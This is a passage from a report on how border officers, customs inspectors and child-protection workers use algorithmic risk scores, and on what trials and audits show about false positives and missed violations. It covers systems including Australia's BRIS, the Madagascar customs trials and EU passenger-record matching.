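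Whether these results count against human judgement depends on how good the model is. An officer who overruled iBorderCtrl, the unproven European lie detector from the previous section, might have been right. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, the model did better than chance, so people who overruled it threw away useful information.

### When software compares the faces

Face-comparison experiments most closely resemble border officers' work, since officers already check whether a traveller matches a passport photo. In these experiments, the algorithm's answer influences people even when it is wrong, but they do not always adopt it.

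Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a decision on whether the faces belonged to the same person. That decision shifted their ratings, and it made no difference whether they believed a computer or a person had made it. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that such decisions had more influence when the faces were masked, which makes them harder to compare.

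In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured how much such advice helps. They showed 129 people in the United States pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. They were right 65.3% of the time before the advice and 78.9% after it. The algorithm alone was right 92.3% of the time, a figure participants knew in advance, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

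The researchers had deliberately made the algorithm wrong on 6 of the 78 pairs. Participants switched to its answer on 16% of trials when it was right (1,513 of 9,288) and on 18% when it was wrong (138 of 774). They gained overall mainly because the algorithm was right far more often than it was wrong. But a flag from the traveller risk score at the start of this section would be wrong 79 times out of 80, so officers who followed it as readily would mostly add false positives.

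People changed their answers most often when they were unsure. They adopted the algorithm's correct answer on 30% of trials where they had been guessing, but on only 7% where they had called their own answer definite. They also changed their answers more often when they saw the faces for 2 seconds (17.7% of trials) than for 10 seconds (14.8%), and the advice improved their accuracy more at the shorter time, so a hurried officer may rely more on software. Hua and colleagues did not find that hurried participants accepted significantly more of the algorithm's errors, but the test was weak because the algorithm made only two errors at each speed.

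Individual performance also varies widely around the average. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the usual error rate at 10–30% but notes that some people are consistently near perfect and others barely beat chance. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the people who were better without help also made better use of the algorithm. Their stated trust in AI was unrelated to how much they used it. An agency that wants to know which officers will use a score well should therefore test them rather than ask about their attitudes.

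### Combining two independent judgements

If officers use advice so inefficiently, an agency could record the officer's judgement and the algorithm's score separately and combine them with a formula, a method called fusion. The result can be more accurate than either alone because the officer and the algorithm may make different mistakes, so one can correct the other.

Combining judgements does not always help. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) reviews work on combining human judgements and concludes that two people's judgements should be combined only when they are about equally accurate on their own. In medical diagnosis, for example, combining doctors' opinions beats the best doctor in a group only if the doctors are similarly accurate. The paper applies the same idea to combining a person's judgement with a machine's.

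In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants were right about 65% of the time and the algorithm 92%. With a gap that large, giving both equal weight would probably have been less accurate than using the algorithm alone, though an officer who is exceptionally good with faces might still improve on it. To tell which officers could improve on a risk score, an agency would have to know how accurate each one is, which is hard to measure because there are few violations.

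Another method gives the officer's judgment more weight only when the algorithm's confidence is low. The EINSTEIN Consortium, which ran the test of border guards described earlier, reports that combining algorithms with examiners can detect morphed passport photos better than either alone. The examiner's view adds useful information when the algorithm's confidence is low, but little when it is high. This method works only if the algorithm's confidence is justified, which an agency would have to check on real documents.

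Dropping the officer is not an option at European borders, at least for now. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that guidelines from the European border agency, Frontex, require human oversight of automatic face matching. (How to arrange that oversight is a matter for the later section on sharing the work.)

### Amigo-boras on Dutch motorways

Researchers in the Netherlands saw that officers did not simply obey the machine, contrary to a common claim. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a police force with military status, checks vehicles on motorways near the Belgian and German borders for irregular migrants, identity fraud and people smuggling. The law limits these checks to 6 hours a day and 90 hours a month on each road, so officers have to choose carefully whom to stop. A camera system called Amigo-boras was meant to help them choose more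 accurately and make fewer unnecessary checks.

The system photographs the front of each vehicle and compares it with risk profiles. If a vehicle fits one, an officer at a computer checks the match and alerts colleagues on the road, who decide whether to stop it. *Objectivity and accountability in migration control using risk assessment tools* (Dekkers, van der Woude and Koulish, 2018) describes 57 ride-alongs between October 2013 and March 2015, totalling about 800 hours of observation. Researchers recorded 330 stops, of which only 10 followed a hit from the system.

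That 3% does not measure how often officers acted on alerts, because the cameras were off during some checks and produced few hits when they were on. But officers also regularly let flagged vehicles pass when they saw a family on holiday or elderly people inside. When they did stop a flagged vehicle, they often said they would have picked it anyway.

Officers had good reason to be sceptical. Official documents described advanced profiling, but the cameras recognised little beyond the number plate. Some profiles also included the type of vehicle, the number of people in it and their age and sex, but officers had to look for these themselves. Three of the four most frequently used profiles linked human trafficking with Bulgarians, Romanians or Hungarians. A system that flags a whole country's vehicles will produce many false positives, and officers who ignore some of its alerts may prevent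 needless stops.

Dekkers and colleagues show that officers kept their discretion, but nobody can check whether officers ignored the right flags. Amigo-boras recorded which vehicles it flagged, but not whether officers stopped them, and the results of stops went into a separate database. The Marechaussee considered matching the two sets of records by hand too much work.

The few ethnographies of border work also describe staff using judgement alongside automated systems. Karine Côté-Boucher's *The Paradox of Discretion* (2016), which draws on interviews with Canadian officers, describes how automated clearance and central risk management had narrowed their discretion, although they still saw it as essential to their job. Alexandra Hall's *Decisions at the Data Border* (2017) describes how British staff who select passengers from travel data interpret the computer's results when deciding whom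 to target. These studies help to explain how staff use a score, but they do not measure errors and so cannot show whether it makes staff more accurate.

### When the detention tool stopped recommending release

American immigration officers gave a risk tool much more influence, at least in one direction. Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people it has arrested. The tool rated each person's risk of absconding and danger to the public. It could recommend detention or release, or leave the decision to a supervisor.

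Dekkers and colleagues also analysed 585 of these cases from the Baltimore area between March and July 2013. Where the tool made a recommendation, the final decision differed from it in 21.9% of cases. Of the 346 people the tool recommended detaining without bond, ICE detained 311 and released 34 outright. The tool recommended releasing only five people, and ICE detained four of them.

On 5 June 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it never recommended release. ICE also cut by about two-thirds the number of cases the tool referred to supervisors without a recommendation. After that, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compares decisions just before and after the change. If nothing else changed abruptly that day, the new software probably caused any sudden jump in the results.

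Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention for many more people, but officers became only slightly more likely to overrule those recommendations. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release.

This looks like obedience, but officers had not obeyed every recommendation. Before the change, they had overruled well over half of the recommendations to release someone, and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence from superiors may explain why they so rarely overruled the tool in favour of release. An officer who expects a supervisor to reverse a release has little reason to order one, whatever the officer thinks of the tool. (The later section on trials in other public services covers judges, who are more independent.)

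Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the tool's algorithm and found that it linked detention to enforcement policy rather than to risk. *The human factor*, a study of officers and supervisors who departed from the tool's recommendations, found that the circumstances in which they worked also affected how they used it. Hausman's result is good evidence that changing a recommendation can change what officers do. It does not show whether the new decisions were more accurate, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have absconded if released.

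The Dutch and American officers responded very differently, but both usually followed their own inclination when a recommendation conflicted with it. The Dutch let cars go that they found unpromising, despite the recommendation, and the Americans detained people whom the tool would have released. Officers' responses may therefore depend as much on what they and their supervisors already want as on how much they trust machines. An officer whose superiors punish misses more than needless searches has a reason to follow high scores and disregard low ones, while an officer under pressure to keep queues short has a reason to do the opposite.

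### From frequent targets to rare violations

Experiments usually include a much higher share of violators than a real border. In Hua and colleagues' face test, half the pairs showed two different people, whereas most travellers use their own passports. People find rare targets harder to spot. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants without an algorithm missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly half when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect among professionals. Tests with frequent mismatches may therefore underestimate how often officers miss impostors without help, and so how much a good algorithm could contribute.

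Mueller and colleagues made their own test more realistic by using mismatches in only 16 of 160 face pairs. They used a real face-recognition system, which made no mistakes on these pairs, and told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 Londoners saw the system's similarity score for each pair, and another group of 56 saw only its verdict of match or mismatch. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody reached the 100% accuracy they would have achieved by following the system every time.

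People who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" than those who saw the similarity score, even in the judgements they made before the verdict appeared, and so risked missing more impostors. A third group of 111 people, who had no algorithm, leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group. The verdict alone may therefore not have worsened a bias that rare mismatches had already caused, while the similarity score reduced it.

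Even one mismatch in ten is far more frequent than violations are at most borders. Suppose an officer at the invented border sees one traveller a minute for eight hours, or 480 in a shift. The score from the start of this section will flag about 10 of them as high-risk, but on average only one flagged traveller in eight shifts will be a violator. It will rate about 430 as low-risk. About once every five shifts, one of these low-risk ratings will be wrong, and the officer will usually release that traveller and never find out.

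The officer could easily conclude from this experience that high-risk flags are nearly always false alarms and that low-risk ratings are always right. Acting on either conclusion would reduce false positives and increase misses, even if the officer had begun by trusting every flag. Real officers have stronger reasons than paid volunteers to worry about a miss, which might keep them alert. Participants in the two face experiments took about 22 minutes on average, too short to show how an officer's use of a score changes after months of false alarms and unnoticed misses.

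## What happened when border agencies used scores

Australia's immigration department began scoring air passengers in 2011 and reported that checks that found nothing then fell by roughly half at Sydney Airport. Canada's agency hopes for the same result from its Traveller Compliance Indicator. But the Australian figures compare one period with another, and they come from the department that built the system. Madagascar's customs agency ran a stronger test, with declarations assigned at random. It found more fraud but also scanned more shipments.

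### Australia's Border Risk Identification System

Klaus Felsche, the department's analytics director, described the Border Risk Identification System (BRIS) at a conference in 2012. According to iTnews' *Immigration targets 'problem travellers' with analytics*, his analysts built it in four months from about eight years of records and installed a prototype at Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane airports. At first it ran on a few desktop computers and sent its predictions to airport staff in spreadsheets, 48 of them a day at Sydney.

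According to slides by Felsche, the software was meant to help the department's 60 airport inspectors choose whom to question among the about 40,000 travellers who arrived in Australia each day. It scored passengers within about 10 minutes of check-in, so the inspectors could choose before the plane landed.

Felsche gave these monthly figures for Sydney. The last two rows follow from them.

| | Manual rules | BRIS |
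|---|---|---|
| Travellers taken aside for checks | 2,500 | 1,200–1,500 |
| Travellers turned back | 55 visa cancellations | Over 60 refusals |
| Hit rate | 2.2% | About 4–5% |
| Fruitless checks | 2,445 | About 1,140–1,440 |

Fruitless checks fell by 41% to 53%, and officers turned back slightly more people. If everything else stayed the same, BRIS let officers stop far fewer innocent travellers without missing more violators.

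One change was in the outcome measured. The earlier figure counts cancelled visas and the later one counts "effective refusals", and Felsche himself said that cancelling a visa is much harder than refusing one. If as few as seven of the 60 refusals would not have met the test for a cancellation, officers with BRIS found fewer violators than before. The change affects the rise in the hit rate less, because the rate would fall back to 2.2% only if about half of the refusals were cases that would not have counted earlier.

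Officers can also raise the hit rate without a new score by halving the number of checks and dropping the least promising ones first. US Customs did this by changing its management. A fair test of BRIS would have compared the checks it selected with the best 1,200 to 1,500 that the old rules could select.

Gavin McCairns, the department's chief risk officer, said in 2014 that BRIS also assessed every passenger for risk, whereas staff had previously sampled only 10% (Lifehacker, *How Border Protection Rolled Out A Major IT Project In 12 Months*). A computer that applied the old rules to every passenger would have had ten times as many people to choose from, and might have raised the hit rate without a statistical model. An agency deciding whether to buy such a model needs to know how much of the gain came from automation alone.

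Even without these problems, the comparison would show only that BRIS beat a set of manual rules. Those rules already determined which travellers officers chose, so the comparison would not measure how well officers choose on their own judgement.

### What BRIS would have missed

The Sydney figures contain nothing about violators whom officers let through. Felsche's slides give some idea of the number, because they report a test of the model on arrivals from December 2006. The data included 2,400 "targets", travellers the department wanted the model to find, and 678,000 others. The slides mark two possible thresholds:

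| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 720 (30%) | 1,440 (60%) |
| Targets missed | 1,680 | 960 |
| Others flagged | 6,780 (1%) | 30,510 (4.5%) |
| Hit rate | 9.6% | 4.5% |

The model ranked passengers far better than chance, since random selection would have had to flag 203,400 innocent travellers to find as many targets (720). It still missed 70% of targets at the stricter threshold. The looser threshold finds another 720 targets but flags 23,730 more innocent travellers, or about 33 for each extra target.

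It is unclear who the targets were. Officers in Sydney were cancelling 55 visas a month under the manual rules, so 2,400 targets in one month must include many people other than those turned back on arrival. Some may have overstayed their visas, which would make the test more convincing because overstayers can be identified from departure records whether or not anyone inspected them at the airport. But a model that predicts overstaying might be bad at finding people with forged documents.

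The analysts built their models on one part of the old data and tested them on other parts. Unless the test data came from a later period, this doesn't show whether the patterns last. The slides also include a simpler profile, which combines a first visit to Australia with lists of 10 visa types, 13 airlines, nine visa offices and three airports, among other things. Travellers who matched it had a 64.3% chance of being a target. With so many conditions, very few travellers may have matched (9 targets out of 14 would give the same percentage). Such a profile can also easily fit chance patterns in one year's data.

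McCairns said that if events at the airports did not match the predictions, "we start to shut it down". This safeguard should remove profiles that generate many fruitless checks, but it can't detect violators with low scores unless officers also check some low-scoring travellers.

Two audits of Australia's border agencies give reason to ask for better evidence, though neither tested BRIS. In 2012, Australia had a separate customs agency with its own passenger profiles. The Australian National Audit Office's *Processing and Risk Assessing Incoming International Air Passengers* found that the agency could not link the results of a search to the profile that had prompted it, so it didn't know which profiles worked. The auditors and the agency linked some of the records, but only with a lot of manual work.

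Coverage was uneven too. The customs unit with the best data assessed about 45% of arriving passengers and chose them by flight, so it could overlook a high-risk passenger on a low-risk flight. The other audit, of how the immigration department enforced visa conditions, found that the department's initiatives were "seldom fully implemented or evaluated", according to The Canberra Times' *Immigration Department criticised in damning visa compliance audit*.

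### Better information for customs inspectors in Madagascar

Customs fraud in Madagascar is mostly undervaluation. Inspectors can discover a wrong quantity by opening the container, but that won't show them whether the declared price is false. In *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when inspectors get better information about undervaluation.

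A declaration goes through these steps:

1. The importer files it electronically.
2. GasyNet, a company that works for customs, gives it a risk score and recommends how to check it.
3. For about 6% of declarations, GasyNet also writes valuation advice, a detailed report on what the goods should cost.
4. The customs service's own risk unit adds comments.
5. An inspector decides whether to examine only the documents or also scan or open the containers, then corrects the value and records any fraud.

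Inspectors recorded fraud in 45% of declarations with valuation advice and 3% of those without. Most of this gap exists because GasyNet writes advice for the declarations that look most suspicious, not because of the advice itself. The gap was still 37.5 percentage points after Chalendard and colleagues adjusted for the risk score, the importer, the inspector, the type of goods and other recorded differences, but GasyNet may also have reacted to warning signs that were not in the data.

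To get round this, they used an instrumental variable, something that changes a declaration's chance of receiving advice but has no other effect on how the inspector handles it. Their instrument was the share of declarations that received advice among those with the same risk score at the same port in the same month. Suppose GasyNet advises on 5% of the declarations with a score of 8 at a port in March and 10% in April. An April declaration with that score is then twice as likely to get advice, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the shipment itself. If inspectors also find more fraud among these declarations in April, the advice probably helped.

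By this method, advice raised the share of declarations with recorded fraud by 21.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 37 points, so the effect is probably large but its size is uncertain. The estimate would be too high if GasyNet wrote more advice whenever it noticed more fraud in a risk group. Chalendard and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for how far importers had undervalued their goods, and the result hardly changed.

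Advice also more than doubled clearance times and made a scan about 13 percentage points more likely. It increased the tax collected by 5.2%. Chalendard and colleagues put the gain at $441 per declaration, compared with a cost of about $250 for the advice. Inspectors could have collected far more, since importers had declared values 37% below GasyNet's on average.

### The randomised trial in Madagascar

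From October 2018 to February 2019, a computer randomly picked 24 high-risk declarations each working day for the risk unit to comment on in detail. The unit had been regarded as dysfunctional and had often copied GasyNet's remarks or written nothing. During the trial, its comments on the selected declarations were more than twice as long as those on the others and far more likely to mention a price. The computer also randomly tagged a smaller group of declarations for monitoring. Inspectors assigned to these saw a message saying that customs would later review how they had handled the declaration.

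The table gives the results for declarations without valuation advice. The first column shows the average for the comparison group, and the other two show that average plus the estimated effects.

| Per 100 declarations | Ordinary comments | Detailed comments | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 20.9 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Fraud recorded | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

Detailed comments raised the rate of fraud findings by 3.1 percentage points, nearly doubling it. Because a computer chose the declarations at random, this means inspectors missed about three fewer frauds per 100 declarations, if the findings were correct.

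The scores did not reduce false positives. Inspectors scanned about 11 more declarations per 100 and found three more frauds, which suggests seven or eight additional fruitless scans. Clearance times rose even for declarations where inspectors found nothing wrong, so honest importers also waited longer. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how one weighs a missed fraud against a needless scan, which is much less of a burden to an importer than a body search is to a traveller.

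Comments that gave a price, a weight or a reference to an earlier shipment seem to have raised fraud findings by 4.7 points, while vaguer ones had no effect. But the computer did not choose which comments would be precise, and the risk unit may have found it easier to be precise about obviously suspicious declarations. Chalendard and colleagues repeated the analysis using differences between the unit's three teams and got similar results.

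For declarations that already had valuation advice, the trial detected no further increase in fraud findings. Only 123 of these declarations received detailed comments, so the trial could easily have missed an increase.

Monitoring led to about 10 more scans per 100 declarations but almost no more fraud findings. The scan estimate is uncertain, and the monitored group was small, at 196 declarations, and started with more high-risk shipments than the comparison group. The pattern is still plausible, because a reviewer can easily see whether an inspector ordered a scan but not how carefully the inspector looked at the result. Closer oversight reduced the number of searches at US Customs, where supervisors also questioned fruitless searches.

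Inspectors in both groups saw GasyNet's risk score, so the trial tested whether a reasoned explanation adds anything to a score, not whether a score improves on officers alone. The trial also measured fraud by what inspectors recorded. Inspectors received 5–20% of the fines they imposed, and at the main port customs judged them partly on how often they found fraud in declarations with valuation advice. Some recorded frauds may therefore have been false accusations. Chalendard and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because undervaluation is so common in Madagascar.

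### When inspectors gain from missing fraud

Valuation advice had less effect when more tax was due. Chalendard and colleagues compared declarations on which the importer owed more than $10,000 in tax, by GasyNet's valuation, with those on which the importer owed less. When the importer had declared half of the advised value, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% in the smaller cases and about 10% in the larger ones. They also cleared large, heavily undervalued shipments faster than small ones that were just as undervalued. The trial of detailed comments showed a similar pattern, but it had too few cases to be sure.

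An honest inspector would pay most attention to the largest sums. Chalendard and colleagues conclude that some inspectors were taking bribes, which are worth more when more tax is due. An inspector's salary was about $11,000 a year, but a senior civil servant told the researchers that some made over $200,000 in informal payments. Threats may also have influenced inspectors, 31% of whom said importers or their agents regularly threatened them. Only 6% of inspectors believed that customs punished unethical behaviour.

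Some of the same researchers later found more direct evidence at the main port, Toamasina. Its computer system was supposed to assign declarations to inspectors at random. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, accomplices in the IT department steered some brokers' declarations to particular inspectors, who cleared them faster and recorded less fraud. About 10% of taxable declarations from 2015 to 2017 were assigned in breach of the rules. Without the scheme, the port would have collected about 3% more tax.

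The most corrupt inspectors still collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they had obtained the most valuable shipments. An agency that ranked staff by this measure would have put them near the top. An evaluation should therefore check that a port's computer actually assigns cases at random, especially if staff can profit from changing the assignment.

A better score can't reduce misses of this kind, because the inspector may already know about the fraud. It could help someone else spot a suspicious release, but only if the agency then acts. The trial in Madagascar took place around a presidential election and after long strikes, and inspectors may have expected the senior managers to leave soon. Corruption may be much less common at other borders, but any officer needs a reason to use the information as well as the ability to understand it.

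### Passenger records in the European Union

An EU directive requires airlines to send booking records to a special police unit in each country. The unit's software checks every passenger against databases of wanted people and stolen documents and, in some countries, against screening rules. An employee must review every match before the unit passes it to the police, customs or another authority.

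European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives the shares of passengers at each stage, shown here as numbers per million:

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic matches | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Not passed on | 2,100 (84%) | 4,800 (81%) |

Reviewers thus discarded about five in six matches, a proportion the Court of Justice of the European Union cites in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), its judgment on the directive. Not all of these matches were software errors. The directive covers only terrorism and serious crime, and some countries tell their staff to drop a match if the person is wanted for something else. In those cases, the software may have identified the right person, but the unit had no authority to pass the match on.

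Many of the genuine errors in Germany come from booking records, which often lack a date of birth, and from software that confuses people with similar names, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), a blog post about an interior ministry reply to parliament. German staff confirmed only 1,960 of 111,588 matches (1.8%) in 2019 and 5,347 of 78,179 (6.8%) in 2020. Better software might explain the improvement, but the pandemic also changed who was flying.

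Officers met 3,593 of the people identified in 2020 at an airport. The authorities were looking for them for these reasons:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| To find out where they lived | 2,352 |
| To arrest them | 460 |
| To record their movements secretly | 457 |
| To check or search them openly | 321 |
| To refuse them entry | 3 |

If only arrest warrants count as hits, about one in 170 automatic matches was a hit. The figures also concern watchlist matches rather than predictions, because Germany had not yet started risk analysis of passenger records. A confirmed hit means that the police were already looking for the traveller, whether or not officers found anything when they stopped that person.

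Manual review clearly protects passengers. Without it, officers applying the directive in 2019 might have stopped up to 4,800 more people per million for no good reason. But most of those people were under suspicion only because the software had matched them, so officers working without it would not have had these false matches to remove. To show that the software improves on officers alone, a country would have to count how many wanted people its border guards find through ordinary passport and database checks, and how many more they find with booking records.

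Reviewers therefore bear most of the burden of false matches. In 2020, German staff reviewed about 73,000 matches that led to nothing. They may also have rejected some correct matches, and when a reviewer wrongly rejects a wanted person's match, the agency misses that person. An agency could estimate how often this happens by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of rejected matches without knowing the first decision.

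The small share of passengers passed on to the authorities, 0.11%, doesn't show whether the system is accurate, because picking passengers at random could produce the same share. The European Commission nevertheless argues that the small number shows the system is well targeted. The unit often doesn't know what happened next, because police forces in some countries give it little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations.

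Individual cases offer better support for the system. One country's unit found that a man wanted for kidnapping and the attempted murder of a 17-year-old was on a flight from Asia. Police arrested him on landing and used his car's navigation system to find the victim's body. In another case, a screening rule flagged someone who might be travelling to a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed that the person belonged to a violent extremist group. The Commission says booking records arrive one or two days before departure, which gives police more time to prepare than check-in data would. These are real benefits, but successful cases alone can't show how many travellers officers stopped for nothing or how many wanted people they missed.

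The campaign network EDRi (2020) criticised the Commission's review for lacking data on complaints about false positives. Such data would be useful but would undercount the errors, since travellers who don't know that a false match caused a check have little reason to complain about it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that in its 2022 judgment the Court recognised that false positives could make a system disproportionate, but set no limit on them and did not address the low base rate.

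### Cargo and vehicle flags in the United States

CBP's Automated Targeting System uses weighted rules to score containers before they reach American ports, and officers use the scores to choose which to inspect. In 2012, GAO recommended that CBP assess the system regularly and set performance targets for it. Regular assessments are important because the weights are set by hand and do not change until someone revises them, but the assessments would test only the scores, not the officers who use them.

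In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using number-plate cameras and an algorithm to flag vehicles with suspicious travel patterns, including some far from the border. Local police sometimes then stopped the driver for a minor traffic offence. The AP described cases in which officers searched drivers and found nothing. These cases show that false positives occur, but calculating a hit rate would require knowing how many flagged vehicles officers stopped and what they found in each.

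Traffic stops could make that number hard to obtain. If the police record only that a driver was speeding, nobody can later tell that a flag prompted the stop, and a fruitless search won't be counted as the algorithm's error. The Dutch motorway cameras had a similar problem because the flags and the results of stops were in separate databases. The Border Patrol would need to record each flag with the stop and its result, and search some comparable vehicles that the algorithm had not flagged.

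### How the evaluations compare

The table covers the systems above for which an agency or researchers have published error figures or something close to them.

| System | Design | Comparison | False positives | Misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIS at Sydney | Before and after | Score against manual rules | Fell by 41–53% | Not measured | The outcome, coverage and number of checks all changed |
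| BRIS on 2006 data | Test on old records | Score alone against chance | 1% or 4.5% of other travellers, depending on the threshold | 70% or 40% of targets | No officers took part, and the definition of a target is unclear |
| Valuation advice in Madagascar | Instrumental variable | Risk score with and without advice | Not measured, but scans rose | Fell by about 22 per 100 declarations, if the findings were correct | Inspectors recorded the fraud themselves and could profit from the result |
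| Detailed comments in Madagascar | Randomised trial | Detailed against ordinary comments | Probably rose by 7–8 scans per 100 declarations | Fell by about 3 per 100 declarations, if the findings were correct | Both groups already had a risk score |
| EU passenger records | Counts before and after review | Software alone against software with reviewers | Reviewers discarded 81–84% of matches, some of them correct but outside the directive | Not measured | No group of officers worked without the software |

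## What stronger trials in other public services found

In Madagascar's trial every inspector already had a risk score, so the results could not show what a score adds for officials who have none. Researchers in child protection and in a bail court have tested this by randomizing whether an official saw a score. Like border officers, these officials have little time and incomplete information, most of their cases will not end badly, and they are free to disregard the score.

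### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a risk score improves how social workers in one large Colorado county choose which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A team of about five social workers usually discusses each report the next weekday morning. The team looks up the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator, which it does in about 30% of cases.

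The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates how likely the authorities are to place the child in foster care within two years. It comes from a logistic regression fitted to about 500,000 past cases, and it depends mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection services. The workers could already look up nearly all of this. The model has no information about the new allegation, so the workers must judge that themselves.

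Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to workers or hidden from them. A household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers then linked the children to hospital records from the whole state. The first three rows of the table are counts per 100 children in the trial, and the last row is per 100 children whom the team chose to investigate.

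| Per 100 children | Score hidden | Score shown | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits for injuries | 16.6 | 13.2 | −3.4 (−7.1 to +0.3) |
| Urgent hospital visits | 54.3 | 47.4 | −6.9 (−15.3 to +1.5) |
| Children among the 1% with most harm | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 (−1.5 to −0.3) |
| Investigations that found an injury | 6.0 | 11.1 | +5.1 (+1.0 to +9.2) |

An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from almost nothing to 0.1. All six kinds of visit became less frequent. These results are good evidence that the score helped, but weak evidence about how much. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the comparison of the worst-affected 1%, and that comparison depends on about 20 children. The trial detected no change in repeat reports or foster care placements, though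 it was too small to rule out a substantial change in placements.

The workers achieved this by changing which families they investigated, while investigating about as many as before. In families they did not investigate, children later came to less harm when the team had seen the score, which suggests that the team missed fewer cases. False positives probably changed less. If only an injury counts as a hit, investigations without a hit fell from 94 to 89 in every 100. Similarly, in the invented border example, doubling the hit rate without cutting referrals hardly reduced the number of innocent people stopped.

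Surprisingly, the workers did not investigate children with high scores any more often than before. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which let them concentrate on the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support, because teams with the score mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new slightly more often. The benefits were concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the trial can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history, with or without an accurate number, would have helped.

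The trial found no sign that the score widened disparities, and the score may have narrowed them. Critics of such tools worry that a score trained on past decisions will reproduce past discrimination. Among children with below-average scores, workers without the score investigated Black children much more often than others, and this gap nearly disappeared when workers had the score. However, the sample included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

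### Would the score have done better alone?

State law requires the agency to investigate some allegations regardless of the score, so the researchers could not use the score alone to decide which cases to investigate. Instead, they ranked the children whose scores had been hidden and asked what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

Where the workers' choice matched the ranking, the researchers already knew the outcome. Where the workers had investigated a child who would not have been investigated under the ranking, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the score. For children who would have been investigated only under the ranking, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation.

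Even on these generous terms, workers with the score did about as well as the score alone, or slightly better. The difference in harm was not statistically significant, so this comparison does not fully support the paper's claim that the combination would outperform automation. The evidence on fairness is clearer. Using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, apparently without preventing more harm to them.

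The result also needs to be replicated. Grimon and Mills report that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated a similar tool in another agency and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. That trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on the children because of the pandemic and a different method of randomisation.

### Call workers with wrong scores

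The Colorado score worked as intended, but a similar score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not, and nobody noticed for some time. The county introduced it in August 2016 to help call workers decide which reports to investigate. A software fault turned some inputs into zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the model should have shown and compared them with what the workers did.

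Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Families who should have received the tool's strongest warning were about equally likely to face an investigation whatever score the screen showed.

Workers were more often misled by scores that were too high than by scores that were too low. They clearly corrected for scores that were too high only in the highest band. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the strongest warning, and they investigated 66% of all families who received it. They still investigated 57% of the families who received it by mistake. Border officers who behaved like this would catch many smugglers whom a faulty score had rated harmless, but they would also search many travellers it had wrongly flagged.

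The call workers had advantages that a border officer may lack. They could hear the caller's account and open the family's real records, which still showed the missing information. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and a new recruit might rely on the score more.

The study judges the workers against the correct score, which is itself only a prediction, so workers who agreed with it were not necessarily right. The investigations offer a partial check. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. But the agency's own staff decide who receives services, and the faulty scores were not assigned at random.

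### Comparing errors that nobody can count

Hospital records cover every child in Colorado, whether or not anyone investigated the family. Bail courts have no such source. They can learn whether a defendant they release offends before trial, but not how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still compare a judge's errors with and without a score.

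Take an invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each group. The last row contains numbers that the court never sees.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 750 | 750 |
| Released and offended (misses) | 120 | 100 |
| Released and did not offend | 630 | 650 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 250 |
| Given cash bail but would not have offended (false positives) | 170 | 150 |

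The argument has four steps:

1. The court counts the misses directly. There are 120 without the score and 100 with it, so the score prevented 20.
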